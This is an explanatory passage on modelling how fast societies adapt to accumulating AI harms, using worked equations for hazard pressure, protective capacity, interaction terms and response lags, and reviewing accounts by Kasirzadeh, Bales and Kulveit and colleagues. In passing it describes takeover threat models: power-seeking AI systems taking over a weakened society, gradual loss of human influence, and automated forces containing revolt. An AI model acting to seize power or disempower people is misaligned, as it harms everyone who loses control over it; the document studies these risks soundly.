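# Modelling how fast societies adapt in AI catastrophe and collapse scenarios

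## What the models describe and the mathematics they use

Models of societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) compare two quantities as they change over time: the harm that AI systems can cause, and the ability of laws, institutions, defences and habits to contain it. Many accounts of AI catastrophe centre on a decisive event in which AI systems seize control, but the comparison matters most in accumulative scenarios, where cyberattacks, job losses, manipulation and other hazards build on one another over years until society can no longer cope. The outcome of an accumulative scenario depends on whether society adapts fast enough to keep the harms manageable, so anyone who describes or models one has to assume a speed of adaptation.

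The adaptation rate, or how fast a society adapts to AI, is hard to observe. A modeller can combine careful data on AI progress with a guess about adaptation, and the guess may determine the outcome. Anyone who builds or judges such a model therefore needs to know when the result depends on the assumed adaptation rate rather than on evidence about AI. Working this out takes some vocabulary and some mathematics, most of it no harder than compound interest.

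### Scenarios and formal models

A narrative scenario describes in prose how events might unfold. A formal model expresses the same kind of claim in equations or a computer program, so that other people can change an assumption and see what follows. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, points out that anyone who imagines the course of an epidemic or a war is already running an implicit model, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. Writing the model down allows sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumptions across a wide range to find the ones that matter.

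To turn the claim "institutions fail to keep up with AI-enabled crime" into a model, a modeller has to specify how fast the crime grows, how fast the institutions improve, and how much spare capacity the institutions had at the start. The claim depends on the same three quantities even in prose, but leaves them vague.

Leaving society's response out of a scenario amounts to setting the adaptation rate to zero. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds something close to this in two well-known gradual scenarios from 2025, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička writes that both include only feedback that makes risks worse, and that both show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Ishizaki and Sugiyama go further in a formal model that assumes "no external disruptions" to AI progress apart from limited resources. These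 writers could reply that societies would respond, but too weakly. That may be right, but it is a claim about the adaptation rate and needs evidence. Jedlička's criticism does not show that responses would succeed either, and Jedlička expects the fear of advanced AI to provoke serious social conflict of its own.

Equations do not supply the missing evidence either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap G between the capability of AI systems and society's capacity to control them:

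G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap is capability minus control, so it widens if capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this is no evidence that capability is outpacing control. There is no agreed scale for measuring either quantity.

### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Developers can withhold or restrict a dangerous capability, or society can change so that the capability does less damage once people have it. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building sea walls. The paper counts only the changes in society as adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion (how widely the capability is available). A law that slows AI development therefore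 belongs in a model's equation for hazards, and also entering it as adaptation would count it twice.

On this account, society has to keep repeating a three-step cycle to adapt. It identifies and assesses a risk, identifies and assesses possible responses, then implements some of them and measures whether they work. Attacks on power grids and hospitals illustrate this cycle.

AI systems that can find flaws in software could let a small terrorist group carry out attacks like those in which state-level attackers cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities. DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's research agencies for defence and health, anticipated the spread of such tools and began to prepare. The next step is to list possible responses and compare their costs and side effects. Governments can make attacks harder to attempt, for instance by detecting intruders earlier. Operators can use AI to find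 and patch flaws before attackers find them. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can rehearse restarting the grid, so that a successful attack does less damage. The third step is to fund the chosen measures and put them in place. The two agencies funded work on hardening infrastructure, including a competition to build AI systems that secure critical software. This step is complete only when grids and hospitals run the safer software and someone has checked whether fewer attacks succeed. If no fewer succeed, the cycle starts again.

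The response lag is the time between a hazard becoming known and a response taking effect. Most of this lag can come after people widely understand the harm. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after that point. They fear that AI problems may arrive faster than institutions can implement solutions, which matters most where damage is permanent. For example, mass unemployment that has already destabilised a country is harder to repair than the first job losses would have been.

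Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to run this cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines societal resilience more broadly, as how well a society's systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". For example, multi-factor authentication helps a society resist cyberattacks, divided networks help it absorb them, offline backups help it recover, and incentives to report incidents help it adapt.

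The same hospital can be resilient under one definition but not the other. If it has good backup generators, it can absorb a shock, which is part of resilience in the report's sense, even if it never learns anything new. To be resilient in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, it must also be able to find and install the next safeguard. A model has to treat these two abilities separately, because the first is a level and the second is a speed. The level is called protective capacity, and it is how much hazard pressure society can absorb at a given time without breaking down. Hazard pressure is the total load that hazards place on society. The adaptation rate is the speed at which protective capacity grows, usually in percent per year.

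Existing measurements mostly concern the level of adaptation rather than its rate. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators for a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. When they tried the method on Australia with public data, they could not easily say whether the country's preparedness was adequate, since nobody has defined adequate preparedness. They also describe the method as a point-in-time assessment. A single assessment, however accurate, cannot give an adaptation rate, which requires at least two assessments made the same way at different dates. Counting safeguards would not reliably measure adaptation either, because, as Bengio and colleagues report, there is little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against AI-related harms.

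### Stocks, flows and feedback

The usual terms for levels and speeds come from system dynamics, a method for simulating quantities that build up and influence one another. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines a stock as an accumulated quantity and a flow as the rate at which it changes. A regulator with 100 inspectors has a stock of 100. If it hires 12 a year and loses 8, the net flow is 4 a year, and after one year it has 104 inspectors. Doubling hiring to 24 a year would bring that total only to 116. Protective capacity is also a stock, so even a sudden political decision changes the flow first and the level later.

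Feedback arises when a stock influences its own flow. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction. Suppose criminals invest part of their takings in better tools, so that every 100 successful attacks in one year bring 10 extra the next. Attacks then go from 100 to 110, 121 and about 133. In a balancing loop, a change sets off a response that opposes it. *System Dynamics*, an introduction from the engineering association IEEE, uses the thermostat as its example. Similarly, suppose a government has 100 units of protective capacity, wants 200 and closes half of the remaining gap each year. Its capacity rises to 150, then 175, then 187.5.

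People's reactions can form either kind of loop. Jedlička cites the bank run, the classic example of a reaction that makes things worse, in which customers who believe a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. So a modeller who adds "society responds" to a diagram still has to argue that the response reduces the harm.

### Linear, exponential and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. S-shaped growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off below a ceiling. The table shows an invented example of each. All three quantities start at 100 and reach 120 after a year, and the S-shaped one has a ceiling of 1,000.

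| Year | Linear: 100 + 20t | Exponential: 100 × 1.2^t | S-shaped: 1,000 / (1 + 9e^(−0.205t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 236 |
| 10 | 300 | 619 | 463 |
| 20 | 500 | 3,834 | 870 |

The type of equation is called its functional form, and the numbers in it, such as the 20 percent, are its parameters. It is hard to tell from early data which form is right. After five years the exponential and S-shaped curves are about 5 percent apart, a difference too small to detect given the error in any realistic measure of AI harm. After twenty years the exponential curve is more than four times as high as the S-shaped one. Ford explains S-shaped growth as a shift in dominance from a reinforcing loop to a balancing one. Anyone who extends an exponential curve for twenty years is therefore assuming that no balancing loop takes over in that time.

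The form of growth also determines how far a delayed response falls short. Suppose a government sizes its response to current hazard pressure and needs two years to put it in place. If pressure doubles every year, the response will cover a quarter of the pressure by the time it arrives. If pressure instead rises from 100 to 140 over those two years, as in the table's linear column, the response will cover 71 percent.

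### Two ways to represent collapse

Some models represent collapse as a threshold that society crosses when hazard pressure exceeds protective capacity. Suppose pressure starts at 50 and grows by 20 percent a year, while capacity starts at 100. With the assumptions about AI held fixed, pressure overtakes capacity after a little more than five years if capacity grows by 5 percent a year, after about sixteen years if it grows by 15 percent, and never if it grows by 20 percent.

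The break-even adaptation rate, here 20 percent, is the rate at which the outcome switches from collapse to survival. It equals the growth rate of hazard pressure. As long as capacity starts above pressure, the size of the starting margin can change when a society collapses but not the break-even rate. If the modeller stops the simulation after ten years and counts every society that has not yet collapsed as a survivor, the break-even rate drops to about 12 percent.

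A threshold model of this kind gives a date but not a probability. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for a critical value of their gap but decline to specify it. They warn that a widening gap may still be safe, that a constant gap may already be unsafe, and that neither the size of the gap nor its growth is the probability of a catastrophe.

Other models have no threshold and instead use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. This differs from hazard pressure, which is a load. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, the US standards agency's guide to how products fail, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. Just as adding up speed over a journey gives the distance, adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of having survived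 so far is e^(−H), the formula in IEEE's *Hazard Function*.

With a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard after a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because the hazard rate applies only to futures in which the catastrophe has not yet happened, and there are fewer of those each month. The difference is small over one year, but over ten years adding the monthly rates would give an impossible 120 percent, while the formula gives about 70 percent.

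The arithmetic assumes that a society never recovers from a catastrophe. NIST reserves hazard rates for things that fail once and are not repaired, but societies sometimes recover. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it leads to permanent loss. If half of all catastrophes led to permanent loss, the 11 percent would fall to a little under 6 percent. They add a separate term for permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

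In a hazard-rate model, adaptation lowers the hazard rate. If the rate stays at 0.01 a month forever, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. If the rate halves at the end of every year, the yearly contributions to the cumulative hazard are 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 0.24, so the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is 21 percent. That probability is 38 percent if the rate falls by a quarter each year, and 70 percent if it falls by a tenth. As in a threshold model, the result depends heavily on the assumption about adaptation, which here can move the probability from about one in five to near certainty with the same hazard rate in the first year. The probability changes gradually, however, while the outcome of a threshold model flips at a single break-even rate.

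## Representing hazards that compound

A simple threshold model treats hazard pressure as a single number that grows at a fixed rate. In an accumulative scenario, the pressure comes from several hazards, and the people who describe such scenarios expect the hazards to compound. Each hazard would make others worse or weaken the ability to respond, so their joint harm would exceed the sum of the separate harms. A modeller has to choose an equation for this, but the main accounts of compounding AI harms are in prose and leave most of that choice open.

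### Three accounts of how AI harms combine

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes the "accumulative hypothesis" that small AI-driven disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

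By 2040 in this scenario, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already destabilised, and the crash sets off riots. Distrust caused by years of disinformation obstructs efforts to restore order. Governments are too consumed by their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

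The effect of the grid attack, which Kasirzadeh calls the tipping point, depends on how fragile society has already become. A less fragile society might recover from the same attack. A model of this scenario therefore needs a stock of resilience, which hazards deplete and recoveries restore, and a series of shocks of different sizes. Suppose resilience starts at 50 units and falls by a net 4 units a year. Society can survive a 20-unit shock at first, but after seven and a half years only 20 units remain, and the same shock causes collapse. Kasirzadeh does not set a value for the critical threshold, and she lists how to calculate the combined effect of smaller risks as an open problem. She recommends system dynamics simulations as the next step.

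Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A modeller can use this division directly, since a model needs a list of hazards, a rule for combining them and a threshold for catastrophe.

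Bales discusses seven hazards: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and employment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some of the links run between pairs. Cyberattacks could spread the knowledge needed to build weapons, for example, and inequality could alienate people and so make them more receptive to disinformation. But seven hazards form 21 pairs, and Bales relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others. This could happen in four ways:

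- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Responding to one harm uses up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain's health system.
- Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix public problems.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

This mechanism is also easier to model because it needs one number for each of the seven hazards, whereas a full set of pairwise links needs at least 21.

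Bales describes several possible points of no return. A small group might use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. People might hand most decisions to competing AI systems and be unable to take them back. A weakened society might also be easier for power-seeking AI systems to take over. Bales treats concentrated power and lost control as catastrophic only if they persist, so a model of these outcomes needs to represent how long they last as well as how severe they are.

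Society's response is mostly assumed. Bales assumes that "harm will result from human failure to adapt", even though change stays slow enough for people to follow. He also notes that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms from AI, but he sets such helpful interactions aside because his subject is how things could go badly wrong. This is reasonable for judging whether a catastrophe is plausible, but an estimate of its probability has to include the helpful interactions.

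*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economy, culture and the state instead of a list of hazards. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve human interests because they cannot run without human participation. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. The losses then reinforce each other, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend.

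Attempts to repair one system can also shift the burden to another. If workers lose their wages and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, the economic problem eases, but people's living standards now depend on their influence over the state, which needs them less than it used to. The point of no return in this account is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over all three systems. Kulveit and colleagues do not know where that threshold lies, but they discuss responses, including limits on AI's influence and ways to strengthen human influence. A model would need a measure of human influence in each system, a strength for each of the six links between the systems, and a threshold. Sahoo's formal model of disempowerment is one attempt to put such a process into equations.

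### Adding, multiplying and interaction terms

The simplest way to combine hazards is to add them, but even this requires a common scale. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but a loss of trust in elections has no comparable price. Suppose a modeller solves this problem and scores three hazards on the same scale as protective capacity, with cyberattacks at 20, job losses at 20 and disinformation at 10. They add up to 50, half of what a society with a capacity of 100 can absorb.

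Adding assumes that each hazard would do the same damage if the others did not exist. A pairwise interaction term relaxes this assumption for two hazards at a time. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the sizes of the hazards and each k is the strength of an interaction, the total pressure P is:

P = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + k₁₂h₁h₂ + k₁₃h₁h₃ + k₂₃h₂h₃

When every k is zero, the total is the simple sum, 50. The modeller can then switch on one interaction at a time, each with a strength of 0.01. Unemployed people may be more receptive to disinformation, which adds 0.01 × 20 × 10 = 2 units. Hackers may steal personal data that makes disinformation more convincing, which adds another 2. An attack that freezes bank payments may do more damage to households that have lost their income, which adds 0.01 × 20 × 20 = 4 and brings the total to 58.

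The modeller could also multiply. Multiplying the raw scores would be a mistake here, because the total would fall to zero whenever one hazard was absent. A more sensible version lets each hazard scale up the effect of the others:

P = 100 × [(1 + h₁/100)(1 + h₂/100)(1 + h₃/100) − 1]

In the example this gives 100 × (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.1 − 1) = 58.4. Expanding the brackets produces the same pairwise terms as before, with every k equal to 0.01, plus a three-way term worth 0.4. Multiplying therefore includes every interaction, with strengths set by the formula rather than by evidence.

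The three rules give similar totals at the start, but the totals diverge as the hazards grow. The table shows what happens if protective capacity and each hazard grow by 20 percent a year.

| Year | Added | Pairwise terms | Multiplied | Protective capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 58 | 58 | 100 |
| 5 | 124 | 174 | 180 | 249 |
| 10 | 310 | 616 | 711 | 619 |
| 15 | 770 | 2,669 | 4,132 | 1,541 |

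If the hazards are simply added together, this society never collapses. With pairwise terms it collapses just after year 10, and with multiplication shortly before year 9. The interaction terms start small but eventually outgrow everything else, because the product of two quantities that each grow by 20 percent grows by 44 percent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The pairwise terms therefore raise the break-even adaptation rate from 20 percent to 44 percent, and the three-way term raises it to about 73 percent. At the start, the interactions account for only 8 of the 58 units, which would be hard to detect with any realistic measure of harm.

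This result depends on the harm from interactions growing without limit, but disinformation can mislead only so many unemployed people. If the harm from interactions levels off at 100 units in the pairwise version, the break-even rate drops back to 20 percent. Interactions can also be negative, as in Bales's example of accidents that lead to better regulation. If cyberattacks pushed online platforms to verify their users, and this reduced disinformation by 2 units instead of adding 2, the starting total would be 54 instead of 58.

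### Shared causes and feedback loops

Harms can rise together without making each other worse. Releasing a more capable AI model could increase cyberattacks, job losses and disinformation in the same year, even if none of them affected the others. A modeller would represent this shared cause by making all three hazards depend on AI capability, and would still add up their harms.

Eliminating cyberattacks achieves more if the three hazards interact in pairs than if they only share a cause. If they only share a cause, it reduces the total by 20 units, from 50 to 30. If they interact, it reduces the total by 26, from 58 to 32, because the remaining hazards also do less damage.

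A shared cause also makes hazards more likely to surge in the same year. Suppose each of three hazards has a 10 percent chance of surging in a given year, and society can cope with two surges but not three. If the surges are independent, all three happen together once in 1,000 years on average. If they all have the same cause, they happen together once in 10 years on average. The average harm per year is the same in both cases, so a model that tracks only averages would not show the difference.

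Hazards can also reinforce each other in a loop. Bales gives the example of disinformation that disrupts society and raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more receptive to disinformation. He considers such loops most worrying when the effect fades slowly with each cycle, or does not fade at all. If disinformation starts at 10 units and each cycle adds half as much as the previous one, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20. If each cycle adds 90 percent as much as the previous one, the limit is 100. The total grows without limit only if that figure is 100 percent or more. A modeller therefore has to estimate how strong a reinforcing loop is, because its existence alone is not enough to predict collapse.

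Harms that use up the capacity to respond belong on the other side of the comparison, in an equation where harm reduces protective capacity. The modeller must not count the same effect twice. If cyberattacks keep officials so busy that disinformation spreads unchecked, the model can represent this as an interaction between two hazards or as a loss of capacity, but not both.

### Why exponential capability does not imply exponential harm

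Using a measured trend in AI capability as the growth rate of every hazard assumes that harm is proportional to capability. Suppose capability doubles every year. If harm is proportional to the square root of capability, it grows by 41 percent a year. If each doubling adds 10 units of harm, harm grows linearly, by 10 units a year.

Some harms also have a ceiling. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs are gone by 2040, so those losses can grow by a factor of only about 2.5 before no such jobs remain. An effect can change direction too. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path on which wages rise as AI improves and later collapse, so a modeller who fitted a curve to the early years would conclude that AI was good for workers.

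AI helps defenders as well as attackers. Bales notes that it could help detect phishing emails and might improve cyber defence more than attack. If the damage from cyberattacks depends only on the ratio of attackers' tools to defenders' tools, and both double every year, the damage stays constant. Similarly, AI adds to the total harm from accidents only if it causes more harm than the systems it replaces.

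Harm can also grow faster than capability. An AI system that can help with nine of the ten steps needed to build a biological weapon may add little danger until a later system can help with the tenth. In early 2025, Bales judged that language models probably did not yet substantially increase the risk of biological weapons, but could do so as they improved. The danger from such a hazard stays close to zero for years and then jumps. A model therefore needs a separate equation relating capability to harm for each hazard, based on evidence about that hazard.

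### Does society resist in these accounts?

Jedlička faults Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for using only reinforcing feedback and for treating people as "relatively static onlookers". He considers the latter implausible because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and unions have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

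The criticism goes too far as a description of the two texts. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path is a zigzag, and she explains that its dips represent local recoveries. Citizens in her account resist surveillance, and riots follow the blackouts. She also writes that society's capacity for self-correction shrinks as harms accumulate, which implies that it had some. Kulveit and colleagues mention "cultural antibodies" and include reform and revolution from below among the links between their systems. Jedlička himself acknowledges that both accounts discuss governance, and that Kulveit and colleagues touch on revolution but expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain it.

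The criticism applies more strongly to the models someone might build from these accounts. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the responses fail or backfire. Resistance to surveillance leads governments to increase it, and political constraints and corporate opposition keep a universal basic income from working. She does not estimate how strong a response would have to be to succeed, and she leaves the point at which balancing feedback can no longer contain a crisis for future research. Kulveit and colleagues propose countermeasures but do not estimate how quickly they would work. A modeller who included only the links that these writers develop in detail would build a model in which society always eventually collapses, whatever the data on AI showed.

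Kulveit and colleagues offer the best reply to Jedlička. They argue that AI may weaken the means by which people resist. Strikes work because employers need their workers. Governments that depend on taxes from citizens have to take some account of what those citizens want, and would have less reason to if they could tax AI companies instead. Mass protests have sometimes succeeded because soldiers and police refused to fire on the crowd, but automated forces might not refuse. If this is right, past resistance is a poor guide, because it took place in societies that could not function without the people who were resisting.

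A model can represent this reply as a balancing loop that weakens as automation spreads. Suppose protest and regulation close half of the gap between hazard pressure and protective capacity each year when people do all the work, and this fraction shrinks in proportion to the human share of work. Once AI does 80 percent of the work, the same effort closes only a tenth of the gap each year. The outcome depends on whether people act while they still have leverage. Jedlička thinks fear may move them to act before the technology arrives, but he concedes there is no assurance that societies could still correct themselves once AI is smarter than people.

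The proportional decline is a guess. If the few remaining workers hold jobs that nobody can automate, a small strike could still stop a whole industry. When American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, the studios still needed human writers, so the strike is evidence only of what workers can do while they have leverage.

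## Choosing an equation for adaptation

A society's response can grow steadily, follow a hazard after a delay, speed up under pressure or break down under it. Each possibility needs a different equation, and the choice of equation can matter more than the numbers in it. This section applies six equations to the same invented example to show how much more the choice can matter.

Hazard pressure X starts at 0.5 and grows continuously at a rate g of 0.4 a year, so after t years X = 0.5e^(0.4t). X rises by 49 percent a year and doubles about every 1.7 years. Protective capacity A starts at 1, and society is overloaded when X exceeds A. A society that never adapted would be overloaded after one doubling, at about 1.7 years. In the table, A′ is the rate at which capacity changes, in units per year, and L is the response lag in years.

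| Form | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly gains | A = 1 + 0.5t | Overload after 4.8 years |
| Proportional growth | A = e^(at) | Overload after 6.9 years if a = 0.3, after 13.9 if a = 0.35, never if a = 0.4 |
| Delayed response | A(t) = 2X(t − L) | No overload if L is under 1.7 years |
| Response to overload | A′ = 0.6 × (X/A) × A | No overload; X/A settles at 0.67 |
| Harm that consumes capacity | A′ = 0.4A − 0.1X | Overload after 10 years |
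| S-shaped hazard, fixed gains | X = 3 / (1 + 5e^(−0.48t)), A = 1 + 0.5t | No overload |

### Fixed gains and proportional growth

Fixed yearly gains could represent a regulator with a constant hiring budget, or a college that trains the same number of security specialists every year. This is often realistic over a few years, because budgets and training places change slowly. Overload occurs when 0.5e^(0.4t) = 1 + 0.5t, which has to be solved numerically and gives t of about 4.8 years.

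Larger gains only delay the overload. Doubling them to 1 unit a year moves it to 6.9 years, and multiplying them by ten moves it to 12 years. An exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line, so a modeller who makes the hazard grow exponentially and adaptation grow linearly has already decided that society will be overloaded, and can only calculate when.

This could be hard to see in early data. Capacity grows by 50 percent in the first year, slightly faster than the hazard, but by the fifth year the same gain of 0.5 units is an increase of only 17 percent. Someone who measured the adaptation rate in the first year and assumed it would last would conclude that society was keeping up.

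Proportional growth suits capacity that helps build more capacity. Trained specialists can train others, for example, and defenders can use the same improving AI systems as attackers. Dividing pressure by capacity gives X/A = 0.5e^((g − a)t), where a is the adaptation rate. Society is overloaded when this ratio reaches 1, which happens after ln 2/(g − a) years. The ln 2 appears because capacity starts at twice the pressure. If it started at four times the pressure, society would have twice as long.

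As a approaches g, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the time to overload grows rapidly. Overload takes 6.9 years at an adaptation rate of 0.3, 13.9 years at 0.35 and 69 years at 0.39. At 0.4 the ratio stays at 0.5 and overload never occurs. An error of 0.05 in the adaptation rate can therefore make the difference between collapse within fourteen years and no collapse, and few estimates of institutional change are that precise.

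This form's weakness is that nothing slows the growth. At a rate of 0.4 per year, keeping up for twenty years would require protective capacity to grow almost 3,000-fold. Automated software defences could conceivably grow that much, but courts and parliaments could not. A modeller who uses proportional growth for all of society assumes that the parts that can grow this fast make up for those that cannot.

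### Responses that follow the hazard

Institutions often respond to a problem they have already seen. Suppose a government looks at current hazard pressure, orders twice the capacity needed to absorb it, and waits L years for that capacity to arrive. After the first delivery, capacity is 2X(t − L), and the ratio of pressure to capacity is constant:

X/A = 0.5e^(0.4L)

This ratio is below 1 only if L is under ln 2/0.4, or about 1.7 years. The start-up period sets the same limit, because capacity stays at 1 until the first delivery and pressure reaches 1 after about 1.7 years. The ratio is 0.75 with a lag of one year and 1.11 with a lag of two. In the second case society is permanently overloaded, even though its capacity grows at the same rate as the hazard after the first delivery.

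If the hazard grew twice as fast, the longest safe lag would halve to about ten months. Ordering more capacity helps, but the safe lag grows only with the logarithm of the order. A government that ordered four times the current pressure could tolerate a lag of 3.5 years once deliveries had begun. It would still be overloaded from 1.7 years until the first delivery, unless it had started ordering before the example begins.

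The effect of a delay depends on whether the response arrives all at once or gradually, as well as on the delay's length. A new law may take effect on a single day, but hospitals replace their software one at a time. If capacity moves gradually towards its target, with an average delay of T years, the ratio approaches 0.5 × (1 + 0.4T), and society is safe for any T up to 2.5 years. An average delay of two years therefore causes overload only if the response arrives all at once, because a gradual response delivers some capacity early.

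A delayed response is easy to defend as a description of legislation, and past cases give some evidence of how long lags last. Its main fault is that it makes institutions purely reactive. Sienicki and Sienicki represent the mismatch in timing by comparing the time between important changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed for an adequate response. They warn that a response time longer than the interval between changes does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can postpone deployment until the response is ready. In the example, the doubled order represents existing restrictions, while postponement would be modelled through X.

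A response can also speed up as the situation worsens. Emergency budgets, public alarm and insurance premiums that rise with claims all work roughly like this. In the example, capacity grows at a rate of 0.6 times the ratio X/A. This adaptation rate starts at 0.3, below the hazard's growth rate of 0.4, so the ratio rises until it reaches 0.67, where the two rates are equal.

With this balancing loop, the model predicts no overload. If the adaptation rate were instead held constant at 0.3, the value measured in the first months, the model would predict overload after 6.9 years. Society keeps up whenever the strength of the response, here 0.6, is at least as large as the hazard's growth rate. If the hazard grew at 0.8 a year, the ratio would approach 1.33 and overload would occur after two years.

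The reassuring result depends on adaptation being able to accelerate without limit. If the adaptation rate could never exceed 0.35, perhaps because too few qualified people were available to hire, society would be overloaded after about 13 years. There is historical evidence for the loop, but little about the limit. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators for their hazards, but argue that this shows only that institutions can improve, not that they will improve enough in a new case.

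Successful protection can also weaken the response. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) uses a model in which a community's preparedness for floods depends partly on its collective memory of past ones. Frequent floods maintain that memory, but strong protection makes floods rare, so the memory fades and people are less prepared when one gets through. For AI hazards, this suggests that the response should depend on the harm people experience, which may be much smaller than the pressure on their defences. One version of the flood model gives trust in warnings the same weight as memory, so warnings can maintain preparedness between disasters as long as people believe them.

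### When pressure damages the response

Harm can also destroy the capacity to respond, as when an attack disables hospital systems or a run of emergencies drives experienced officials to resign. In the example, capacity would grow at 0.4 a year if nothing went wrong, but every unit of pressure destroys c = 0.1 units of it each year:

A′ = 0.4A − 0.1X

The solution is A = (1 − 0.05t)e^(0.4t). Both quantities contain the factor e^(0.4t), which cancels when they are compared, so society is overloaded once 1 − 0.05t falls to 0.5. This happens after 10 years, even though the underlying growth rates are equal. Halving c to 0.05 doubles the time to 20 years.

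When overload begins, capacity has grown 27-fold and is still growing at 0.3 a year. An observer would see larger budgets and more staff every year, and would notice the problem only by comparing them with the hazard.

To avoid overload altogether, the underlying adaptation rate must be at least the starting value of g + c × X/A, which is 0.45. Under plain proportional growth, a larger starting margin only delays overload. When harm consumes capacity, doubling the initial capacity to 2 lowers the break-even rate from 0.45 to 0.425, because harm consumes a smaller share of the capacity. Preparing early can therefore prevent overload as well as delay it.

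The sign of c is debatable. An attack that occupies security staff for a month may also reveal the flaw that made it possible. If the lessons from an attack add more capacity than the attack removes, c is negative and each unit of pressure adds to capacity. Both effects probably occur, and which is larger may depend on how heavy the pressure is.

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) simulates a situation in which this balance reverses. It draws on two disasters, the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife that killed 583 people and the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes*. In each, a crew faced many small interruptions that it could have handled one at a time. In the simulation, unresolved interruptions accumulate in a stock. Stress is the speed at which the crew needs to clear them divided by its normal speed. Moderate stress makes the crew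 work faster, which reduces the stock. Beyond a certain point, stress causes errors and confusion, so the crew clears fewer interruptions and the stock grows faster.

Rudolph and Repenning then raised the rate of new interruptions for a single minute. The simulated crew handled a 100 percent increase and returned to normal, but after a 120 percent increase it collapsed and did not recover, even though the rate had gone back to its old level.

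The worked example can reproduce this if the adaptation rate is 2r(1 − r), where r is pressure divided by capacity (X/A). The rate is highest, at 0.5, when pressure is half of capacity, and it falls to zero at the point of overload. Without a sudden event, r falls from 0.5 towards 0.28 and the society becomes safer. If an event raises the initial pressure by 40 percent, r rises to 0.70, but capacity still grows at 0.42 a year and the society recovers. If the event raises it by 50 percent, r rises to 0.75, capacity grows at only 0.375 a year, and overload follows in less than three years.

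This form explains how a society could cope well for years and then fail suddenly, but the evidence for it comes from a different setting. The inverted-U relationship between stress and performance, the Yerkes–Dodson law, is controversial in psychology. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for tasks that people must finish within minutes or hours, but report that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find it. A modeller who applies it to governments over decades needs separate evidence that governments respond to overload as crews do.

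### A hazard that levels off

The fixed yearly gains in capacity that fell behind after 4.8 years are enough if the hazard follows an S-curve. Suppose pressure again starts at 0.5 and initially grows at a proportional rate of 0.4 a year, but levels off at 3. Pressure then never rises by more than 0.36 units a year. Capacity starts higher and rises by 0.5 units a year, so pressure never catches up.

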